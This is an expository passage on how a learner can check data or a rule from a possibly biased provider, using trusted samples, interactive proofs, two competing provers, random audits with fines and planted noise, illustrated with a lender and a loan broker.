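None of these measures ensures that the plan itself is fair. A broker can register a survey of his wealthiest branch, follow it exactly and hand over a complete log. The lender will at least know which branch the records came from, but it can't use them to learn how income predicts repayment elsewhere. Even if the data are complete and genuine, an analyst can still choose a convenient method unless the learner restricts the choice of estimator.

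## Checking the provider's data and the hypothesis

The lender can use a registered plan or a complete log to see what the broker selected from, but not to check whether the records are true. For that, the lender needs information that doesn't come from the broker. The simplest kind is a *trusted sample*, a small dataset that the learner collected itself or otherwise knows to be genuine.

### When a trusted sample beats the provider

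Suppose again that the lender scores applicants on income alone and the broker wants the weight to be 0.1 too high. The lender has m trusted records, and an estimate based on just one of them would have a variance of σ² = 0.25. The estimate based on all m then has an expected squared error of σ²/m. If the lender instead deploys the weight that the broker's data support, the squared error is b² = 0.01. The two are equal when

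m = σ²/b² = 0.25/0.01 = 25.

With fewer than 25 trusted records, the lender does better to rely on a broker it knows to be biased. If the bias were half as large, the threshold would be 100 records.

With 25 records, averaging the lender's own estimate with the broker's report is worse than using either source alone if the broker knows that the lender will average them. Because averaging halves his exaggeration, the broker adds 0.2 instead of 0.1. The deployed weight is then 0.1 too high on average and also contains half the error of the lender's estimate, so the expected loss is 0.0125. If the broker still exaggerated by 0.1, the average would have a squared error of 0.005, half that of either source. More generally, if the report's share of the average is α, the broker exaggerates by b/α.

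The lender can avoid this by committing to deploy whatever weight the broker requests, up to a limit of 0.05 above its own estimate, and to deploy the limit if he requests more. As with the fixed cap, the broker gains nothing by exaggerating. His best request is the same whatever the lender's estimate is, so the lender doesn't have to keep its estimate secret.

The table gives the lender's expected loss when its estimate has normally distributed errors. Relying on the broker alone costs 0.010 in every row.

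| Trusted records | Own estimate alone | Equal average | Best limit above own estimate | Loss with that limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.025 | 0.016 | 0.18 | 0.0090 |
| 25 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.05 | 0.0064 |
| 100 | 0.0025 | 0.011 | 0.003 | 0.0024 |

The limit helps most when the two sources are about equally good. With 100 trusted records, the lender hardly needs the broker, and with 10, its own estimate is too noisy to limit the broker much.

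A stricter lender might reject any report above the limit and use its own estimate instead. The broker would then ask for slightly less than he wants, because a small reduction barely increases his loss and makes the lender more likely to accept his report.

### Testing the error of one rule

The broker may offer a finished rule instead of data. Suppose it accepts or rejects each applicant, and its loss is the share of wrong decisions. The lender can measure this on trusted records. By *Hoeffding's inequality*, the probability that the error rate on n independent records differs from the true rate by more than ε is at most

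2e^(−2nε²).

The lender needs 738 records to get within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. This holds however complicated the rule is and however many others the broker tried first. The only condition is that the lender draws the records after the broker has fixed the rule, because otherwise the broker could fit the rule to them.

A rule with a known error rate may still be far from the best in its class. *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) points out that a loss of 15% could be excellent or very poor compared with the rest of the class. If the lender knew that some rule in the class made almost no errors, it could reject any rule with a noticeable error rate. Otherwise it has to find out how well the other rules do.

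The lender would need 3,501 records to measure the error rates of a million rules at once with the same precision and confidence. For an infinite class of rules, the number of records depends on the *VC dimension* d, the largest number of points that rules in the class can label in every possible yes-or-no combination. Finding a rule whose error rate is within ε of the best takes a number of records proportional to d/ε².

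Testing the loss is also a poor way to detect a small bias. Suppose the lender uses squared loss and incomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A weight that is 0.1 too high adds only 0.0033 to the average loss, and measuring the loss that precisely would take about 166,000 records by Hoeffding's inequality. A hundred trusted records are enough to estimate the weight itself with a standard error of 0.05. Because the loss changes very little near its minimum, the broker can shift the rule slightly without failing the test, but the shift also does the lender little harm.

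### Proving that no other rule is much better

Goldwasser and colleagues ask whether the party that found the rule can help prove that the rule is close to the best. They use an *interactive proof*, in which an untrusted *prover* exchanges messages with a *verifier* that has some data of its own. Here the broker is the prover and the lender is the verifier. At the end, the lender either accepts a rule or rejects the broker's claims.

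The protocol must meet two conditions. *Completeness* requires that if the broker follows the protocol, then with probability at least 1 − δ the lender accepts a rule within ε of the best in the class. *Soundness* requires that no matter what the broker does or how much computing power he has, with probability at least 1 − δ the lender either rejects or accepts such a rule.

Soundness holds whatever strategy the broker uses, so the lender doesn't need to know the broker's bias. But the broker can still choose the rule he likes best among those within ε of the optimum, or refuse to cooperate and leave the lender with no rule.

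A simple example is the class of rules that accept everyone whose income is at or above some cutoff. Suppose the broker proposes a cutoff of 0.5 and states that 10% of all applicants are below it and would repay, while another 10% are at or above it and would default. The rule then makes errors on 20% of applicants. Any lower cutoff would accept the same defaulters, and any higher one would reject the same repayers, so every cutoff makes errors on at least 10%. By checking both percentages on a modest number of records, the lender can verify that the proposed rule makes at most twice as many errors as the best one.

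An honest broker can always produce such a proof if incomes vary continuously. As the cutoff rises, the rule rejects more repayers and accepts fewer defaulters, so at some cutoff it rejects as many repayers as it accepts defaulters.

Goldwasser and colleagues extend this to rules with d separate cutoffs, one for each of d groups of applicants. The broker now makes a pair of claims about each group. Checking every claim separately would take a number of records proportional to d, but the lender only needs to test whether its records fit the claimed frequencies as a whole. For example, if the broker claims that all the categories are equally common, the lender can count the pairs of its records that fall in the same category. Any other set of frequencies makes these matching pairs more common. Since n records form about n²/2 pairs, the lender sees enough matching pairs once n is roughly the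 square root of the number of categories.

Up to constant and logarithmic factors, the lender can therefore verify a rule with 10,000 cutoffs using about 100 records, but needs about 10,000 to learn one. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that without the broker's help, the lender would need close to d records even to estimate how small the error could be.

For other classes of rules, verifying a rule takes about as much data as learning one. In the paper's example, each rule rejects exactly half of a large set of applicant types. Every applicant would repay, so the best rule is the one whose rejected types apply least often. To check the broker's choice, the lender has to know a good deal about how often each type applies, which takes about as many records as learning the rule itself.

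Mutreja and Shafer (2022) prove in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms* that the saving is at most quadratic. For any class of VC dimension d, a verifier that must work for every distribution needs at least on the order of √d/ε² records. They also give a protocol for rules that accept incomes in any of d separate bands, which needs about √d/ε^2.5 records.

*Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto, 2026) reduces this to √d/ε², the lowest possible. The broker sends a complete description of the population along with the best rule. The lender compares the description with its own records, looking only for differences that would change the error rate of some rule in the class. If it finds none, it can work out from the description whether the rule is the best. The method also covers rules that accept applicants in any of k separate boxes defined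 by several features. For these rules, the number of records grows as k^(6/7) times a power of log k. With two features, the logarithms outweigh the saving until k reaches about 10²⁴, so the result for boxes is of purely theoretical interest.

### Certificates that anyone can check

An interactive proof convinces only the lender that takes part in it. *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (Ngo and Kim, 2026) shows how a provider can publish a rule with a certificate that any user can check later without contacting the provider.

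Their method applies to learning algorithms that use the data only to estimate averages, such as the average slope of the loss at each training step. The algorithm may choose each average based on earlier estimates, so it can gradually overfit a dataset it reuses. To estimate k averages chosen this way reliably, the best known methods need a number of records that grows roughly as √k, which is essentially the lowest possible.

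For an algorithm that makes no random choices, the certificate is the list of answers. The user reruns the algorithm with these answers to recover the questions, then checks all the answers against its own records. The certificate fixed the questions before the user looked at those records, so no overfitting can occur, and the number of records needed to check k answers grows only as log k. To check 1,000 answers to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, the user needs 2,120 records, compared with 738 for a single answer.

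The check also protects a lender against data from the wrong population. If the broker trained the rule on his wealthiest branch, its answers will fail the check against the lender's records unless the differences between the populations are too small to matter to the algorithm. A biased broker can still skew every answer by up to the tolerance. The algorithm's guarantee allows for this, since Ngo and Kim assume that the algorithm works with any answers within the tolerance, even those an adversary chose.

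### Hiding known answers among the questions

Sometimes the lender has plenty of applicants on file but doesn't know who repaid, while the broker does. The lender can send him the list and ask for the outcomes. If it already knows some of the outcomes, it can mix those applicants in at random without telling him which they are.

If the broker falsifies 5% of his answers and the lender knows k outcomes, he escapes detection with probability 0.95^k, which falls below 5% once k reaches 59. This check needs far fewer known outcomes than the 738 it took to measure an error rate to within five points, because one contradiction exposes a lie, whereas measuring an error rate meant estimating a frequency. If the broker passes the check, the lender can be fairly confident that fewer than 5% of the answers are false. False answers then change any rule's measured error by less than five points, and the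 lender can run ERM on the whole list.

*On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (Gur, Rajgopal and colleagues, 2024) extends this technique to algorithms that choose which examples to ask about, for instance by comparing applicants who differ in only a few features. A randomly drawn applicant might stand out in a list of such questions. The paper shows that for some algorithms, each question looks random by itself even though the whole list has a pattern. The lender can therefore start with an applicant whose outcome it knows and build the rest of the list around her. If the broker lies about one question in a list of 100, the lender catches him 1% of the time. After 300 such lists, he has only about a 5% chance of escaping.

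This can greatly reduce the data a verifier needs. One task is to find a group of yes-or-no features for which the label tends to depend on whether an applicant has an odd or an even number of them. The number of examples the verifier needs depends on the required accuracy but not on the number of features, whereas the earlier protocol of Goldwasser and colleagues needed more examples as the number of features grew. However, the result assumes that every combination of features is equally common, which is far from true of loan applicants.

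Gur and colleagues also prove that an honest prover with unlimited computing power can help a verifier learn any class, under any distribution, with a number of labeled examples proportional to 1/ε. They assume that an applicant's features completely determine the label, so their result does not contradict Mutreja and Shafer's lower bound of √d/ε², which comes from cases in which the labels are partly random.

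### Two providers who can expose each other

With two brokers, the lender may need to check only a single record. Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2025), in *Refereed Learning*, assume that at least one of two provers is honest, but that the learner doesn't know which. Suppose the brokers promote rival rules and the lender wants the one that makes fewer errors. The lender sends both brokers the same list of applicants and asks for all the outcomes. If the answers match, they are true, since at least one broker is honest. If they differ, the lender investigates one applicant on whom the brokers disagree and uses all the answers of the broker who was right about that applicant.

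A random list of applicants is of little use if both rules are very accurate. If one rule is wrong about one applicant in a million and the other about two, the list will seldom include any of those applicants. Canetti and colleagues therefore have the provers establish totals for the whole population. One broker states how many errors a rule makes among about a million applicants, and how many of those errors are in each half of the group. The other broker names a half for which the figure is false. The first broker then divides that half in the same way, and they repeat this until, after 20 rounds, only one applicant is left and the lender checks her record. If a total is false, the figure for at least one of its halves must also be false, so an honest opponent can always trace a false total to a single record.

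By combining such steps, a learner can choose a rule whose error rate is at most 1 + ε times that of the better one, while checking the true label of only one example. With a single prover, it would have to check almost every example. But the provers may have to do an enormous amount of work, and the learner must be able to choose which example it checks. If it gets only random labeled examples, it needs at least 1/η of them to guarantee an error rate within η of the better rule's.

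Canetti and colleagues suggest that two provers with opposing interests may be as good as one honest prover, and note that a related protocol is in commercial use to keep competing parties truthful. But two brokers who both want higher weights may give the same false answers, leaving the lender no disagreement to investigate.

The direction of the biases also matters when the lender can't check anything. Krishna and Morgan's *A Model of Expertise* (2001) adds a second expert to Crawford and Sobel's model. Both experts know the truth and report in turn. If their biases have the same direction, consulting both is never better than consulting only the less biased one. If the biases have opposite directions, the second expert always helps, and the decision maker can learn the exact truth if the experts can rebut each other.

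With two or more weights, the biases needn't be opposed. Battaglini's *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (2002) shows that two experts can reveal everything as long as their biases point along different lines, however large the biases are. Suppose the true weights are (0.6, 0.4), the first broker's bias is (0.3, 0.1), and the second's is (0.1, 0.3). The lender asks each broker for the position of the true weights along the other's bias. The first broker, who mainly wants a higher income weight, therefore reports w₁ + 3w₂, which is 1.8, and the second reports 3w₁ + w₂, which is 2.2. The lender then solves the two equations to find the true weights.

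Neither broker can gain by lying alone. If the broker with the bias (0.3, 0.1) reports 1.9 instead of 1.8, the solution moves to about (0.59, 0.44). The other broker's answer fixes 3w₁ + w₂ at 2.2, so the lie can only move the weights at right angles to the liar's bias, and any such move takes them further from his target of (0.9, 0.5).

But this equilibrium requires the lender to know the directions of both biases, and the brokers could gain by lying together. The equilibrium also becomes unreliable as the biases get closer to parallel, because the two questions are then nearly the same and small errors in the answers cause large errors in the weights.

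### Random audits with penalties

The lender can also threaten to fine the broker if it finds a false record. Let G be the broker's gain from a successful lie, F the fine, and p the probability that the lender finds the lie. If it does, it corrects the weight, so the broker loses the gain and pays the fine. On average, lying earns him

(1 − p)G − pF,

which is negative when p is above G/(G + F).

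In the earlier example, honesty cost the broker $10,000 compared with his ideal weight. A fine of $90,000 would deter him from lying if the lender found the lie at least 10% of the time. Without a fine, the lender would have to find it every time. A larger fine lets the lender audit less often, but only up to the amount the broker can pay.

The lender doesn't have to audit every record. Suppose the broker has to falsify 5% of the labels to raise the weight by the full 0.1, and that falsifying fewer raises it proportionally less. If the lender checks three labels at random, it catches the full lie 14% of the time, which is enough to deter the broker from telling it. But he can still profit from a smaller lie. If he falsifies 1% of the labels, he raises the weight by 0.02, which is worth $3,600 to him. Three checks catch him 3% of the time, which costs him about $2,800 on average.

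Small lies tempt the provider because the first small step towards his target benefits him most, while his risk of being caught grows roughly in proportion to the number of labels he falsifies. The lender has to check five labels to make every lie unprofitable, which is still far fewer than the 59 it needed when there was no fine and it had to catch the lie almost every time.

Fines are less attractive when brokers make innocent mistakes. If 1% of an honest broker's labels are wrong by accident, five checks find an error about 5% of the time, and he pays an average of about $4,400 in fines. The lender can compensate him with a fixed fee, but he still risks a $90,000 fine. The lender may also need an independent auditor to make the threat of audits credible, because once the threat has made brokers honest, the lender can save money by skipping the audits.

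Random checks can work without fines if a few undetected errors do little harm. In *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (2025), a prover runs compute-intensive calculations to trace a model's behavior to its training data, and the verifier repeats a small random subset of them. As the permitted error ε shrinks, the verifier's work grows in proportion to 1/ε² instead of 1/ε³, because the method still gives a good estimate if a limited number of false results go undetected.

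### Planted noise as bait

Sometimes the learner has genuine data and relies on an outsider for the hypothesis. The outsider may try many models and report one that fits by chance. If the data are already public, registering a plan doesn't prevent this, because the outsider could have tried the models before registering.

Echenique and He (2021), in *Screening p-Hackers*, propose that a statistical agency publish a copy of the data with random noise added, keep the original, and test any proposed model on it. They distinguish *mavens*, who know the subject well enough to consider only a few models, from *hackers*, who know nothing about it and try every model.

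In the paper's example, three of 20 variables determine an outcome, and the dataset has only 20 observations. There are 1,140 possible sets of three variables, and the policymaker accepts a model if it fits the data better than 95% of these sets would. Without added noise, the hacker has more than a 70% chance of finding a wrong model that passes. The maven has narrowed the choice to the right model and one wrong one, and proposes whichever fits better.

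Echenique and He value a policy based on the right model at 1, a policy based on a wrong one at −1, and no policy at 0. The average value is 0.562 when the researcher is a maven and −0.702 when the researcher is a hacker. These figures imply that the policymaker would do better to ignore all researchers' findings if more than 44% of researchers were hackers.

The added noise makes some wrong models fit the published data by accident. Suppose this happens to one wrong model in 100 (an invented figure). A maven comparing two models will seldom come across such a model, but a hacker who searches all 1,140 will find about 11. The hacker can't tell them from models that fit the original data, and if he proposes one, it will probably fail the test. Echenique and He prove that in their setting, some noise is always better than none, although too much would prevent mavens from finding the right answer.

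An agency could get a similar effect by withholding some observations and testing models on them. But adding noise also works when observations depend on one another, as in a social network, where it isn't obvious how to divide the data.

The bait becomes less effective over time if the agency has to publish the data it uses for its tests. Echenique and He consider an agency that regularly releases new noisy copies of its data and tests each finding on the next copy. Hackers can average the copies, and averaging 25 of them cuts the standard deviation of the noise to a fifth. Eventually the agency does best to stop adding noise.

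### Labels that express a judgement

These checks work only if there is a fact to check, such as whether a borrower repaid, even if the lender has to wait years to find out. It is partly a matter of opinion whether an applicant is well qualified, how relevant a web page is to the query "Jaguar", and which of two responses from a language model is better.

If a search company hides pages it has already scored among those it sends to a labeler, the number of contradictions alone won't show whether the labeler is lying or sincerely disagrees. With 59 hidden pages, a labeler who sincerely disagrees with the company about 5% of pages has about a 95% chance of contradicting it at least once, the same chance as one who lies about 5% of them. If the company fines labelers for disagreeing, they will try to guess its opinion instead of giving their own, and the company will pay for scores it could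 have produced itself.

A second labeler doesn't solve the problem, because the company has no record to consult when the two disagree. The company can detect carelessness by showing a labeler the same page twice, but a car enthusiast who always gives pages about the animal a low score will pass this check.

The learner can sometimes ask the provider for a fact instead of a judgement. Instead of asking the broker how well qualified past borrowers were, the lender could ask whether they repaid, and check the answers against its own accounts. But the resulting model would predict repayment, and the lender may have wanted the broker's opinion because it covers things that past repayments don't reveal, such as how an applicant would cope with losing her job.
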